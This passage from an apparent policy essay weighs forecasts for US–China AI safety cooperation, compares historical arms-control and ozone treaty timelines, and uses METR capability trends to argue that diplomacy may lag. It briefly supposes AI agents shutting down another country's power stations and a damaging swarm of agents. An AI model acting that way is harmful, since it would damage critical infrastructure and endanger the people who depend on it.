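In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer to protect its own citizens, whatever the other does. The two governments would share warnings and ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. They would have to choose carefully what to share, because research on testing for an ability can also help people build it. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to a rival.

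Talks could also make each side less afraid of the other. Without any information, leaders will assume that the rival is ignoring safety to go faster. American officials can't just take their Chinese counterparts' word that they take a risk seriously, but in a long technical discussion they can usually tell whether those counterparts have thought about it. This could slow the race a little if both sides are racing mainly out of fear, but not if each wants to win, because parallel safety work doesn't restrain a government any more than its own interests already do. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

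Salib is more hopeful about a binding deal, provided Washington is willing to apply trade pressure. In the deadlock described earlier, each state gets 3 if both race and 1 if both restrain themselves, so neither wants an agreement. Suppose Washington threatens measures that would lower China's payoff by 2.5 for as long as it races. China would then get 0.5 if both race, less than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint, so it would have a reason to negotiate. But if the measures stay in place whatever China does, it would get −1.5 from mutual restraint and would still do better by racing.

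The existing chip restrictions look more like the second case. Bessent talked about keeping America's lead and did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for a limit on AI. The pressure may also be weakening. He said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence because it wanted to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Pressure on China does not change what the US government wants, either. In a deadlock the United States also prefers racing, and Trump's statements suggest that he does. American voters and company leaders might persuade him or his successor otherwise.

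Sheehan and Salib disagree about bargaining. Sheehan argues that China must not use the AI dialogue to offer more safety in exchange for chips, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. This is a good argument about testing, since officials who don't care about safety can run an easy test and announce that the model passed. It is weaker for a cap on training, because a reluctant government can comply as well as an enthusiastic one if others can count its chips and see how it uses them.

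Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) offers a third forecast, that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The paper, published in March, also said that competition between the two powers had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. Two months later the two powers agreed to talk, without any disaster. Their agreement counts against the paper's description of a standstill but hardly against its forecast, which was about substantive and lasting rules.

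Crises have sometimes produced agreements quickly. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a hotline and to a treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground. But Covid-19 killed millions of people, and governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the virus appeared. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, and it took no part.

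Preparation seems to explain some of the difference. Diplomats had discussed a test ban for years before the missile crisis, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. Blame probably mattered too, since Washington and Beijing spent much of the pandemic accusing each other over where the virus came from. If an American company's AI agents shut down Chinese power stations, the political response might resemble the one to Covid more than the one to Chernobyl, with Beijing demanding an explanation that Washington found embarrassing to give.

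Everything the two leading powers have done on AI so far fits the forecast that rivals will agree only where neither gives up anything it values. The most pessimistic forecast, that rivalry will defeat any deal, is already wrong if taken literally, because the two powers have agreed on an incident channel. Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control points toward this more pessimistic view, and concern about relative gains could strengthen their case as AI becomes more powerful.

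A dialogue and a channel with undefined duties also fit the other three forecasts. Sheehan would expect both, and neither contradicts Salib or Chatham House. Other events would be needed to distinguish between the four forecasts.

| Forecast | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure can produce a binding deal (Salib) | China accepts a limit in return for an end to a particular threat | China accepts the losses and relies on its own chips |
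| Each country will make its own AI safer (Sheehan) | Both adopt similar tests without a treaty | Either drops its tests in order to move faster |
| Binding rules will follow a crisis (Chatham House) | A disaster leads quickly to a limit that lasts | The powers accept a limit without a disaster, or a disaster leads only to accusations |
| Rivalry will defeat any costly deal | Years of talks produce only cheap promises | A leading power accepts a limit that hurts, and keeps it |

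For incident reports and testing, Sheehan's forecast seems the most likely, because both governments can gain without giving up their competitive position. A cap on training is much less likely under present leaders. It would need a change in both Washington and Beijing, and a crisis is one of the few things that could bring that about in both at once.

### Whether diplomacy can keep up

The ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from a convention without limits to a protocol with binding cuts, which people often call fast. Negotiators of an AI treaty may not have that long. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that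 this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 8.3 times in 30 months, growing about 320-fold. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so by the end of that period they could complete tasks that would take a person more than four years of full-time work.

This is an illustration, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can work on a task 320 times as long isn't necessarily 320 times as dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the doubling rate. If task length doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, it would grow about 20-fold in the same period.

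Even so, slow talks would cause practical problems. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold set at the start of the talks would be about 88 times too high by the end. Negotiators could include a rule for adjusting the threshold, but the political bargain might also be out of date. A country that was far behind when the talks began might have caught up, or a leading country might think it was close to winning.

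Optimists can reply that governments don't have to wait for a full treaty. Some earlier agreements came much faster.

| Agreement | Counted from | Months to signature | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report nuclear accidents, 1986 | Chernobyl | 5 | 2.6-fold |
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis | 8 | 5-fold |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The start of serious negotiations | 9 | 6-fold |
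| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The Vienna Convention | 30 | 320-fold |
| American–Soviet freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | The start of talks | 30 | 320-fold |

The accident convention and the hotline required only communication. The freeze on missile launchers restricted weapons that both sides valued, and it took far longer, even though it was only an interim agreement meant to last five years while diplomats worked on a better one. The Montreal Protocol appears twice because its speed depends on when one starts counting. Its negotiators moved quickly at the end partly because the earlier ozone convention had already given them a forum. Even after the protocol was signed, the first limit on CFCs didn't take effect until July 1989.

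Governments have occasionally restrained themselves even faster by acting without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and President Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. No inspectors checked that either country kept its word. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons within eight months of a Soviet proposal, also without inspections. That pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing with a large series it had prepared in secret.

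An AI pause on the 1958 model would be risky, because a state that secretly prepared to break it might gain a decisive lead. But even a three-year pause would be long for AI. Amodei hopes for only "an extra year or two" from pacing.

A quick interim agreement would help most if it slowed AI development. Suppose that six months into the talks, the powers agreed on measures that lengthened METR's doubling time for task length from 3.6 months to 7.2. Task length would then grow 32-fold over the 30 months instead of 320-fold, and the AI systems being regulated would be closer to those that existed when the talks began. The interim agreements that governments can reach fastest, such as a hotline, mostly leave the speed of AI development unchanged. They would make emergencies less dangerous but wouldn't give negotiators more time to finish the treaty.

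Diplomacy has been slow by this standard. Six months passed between the May summit and the Shenzhen meeting, long enough for task length to triple at METR's rate, and the governments still had not said publicly what counts as an incident. Amodei feared a damaging swarm of agents, which could be possible between March and September 2027. Britain's main chance to get its compact adopted is the G20 leaders' summit, which usually takes place near the end of the year. Trump and Xi are due to meet sooner, at the Miami summit in mid-December 2026. They could decide there which incidents to report and how quickly, which would require only a page of text and no inspectors.
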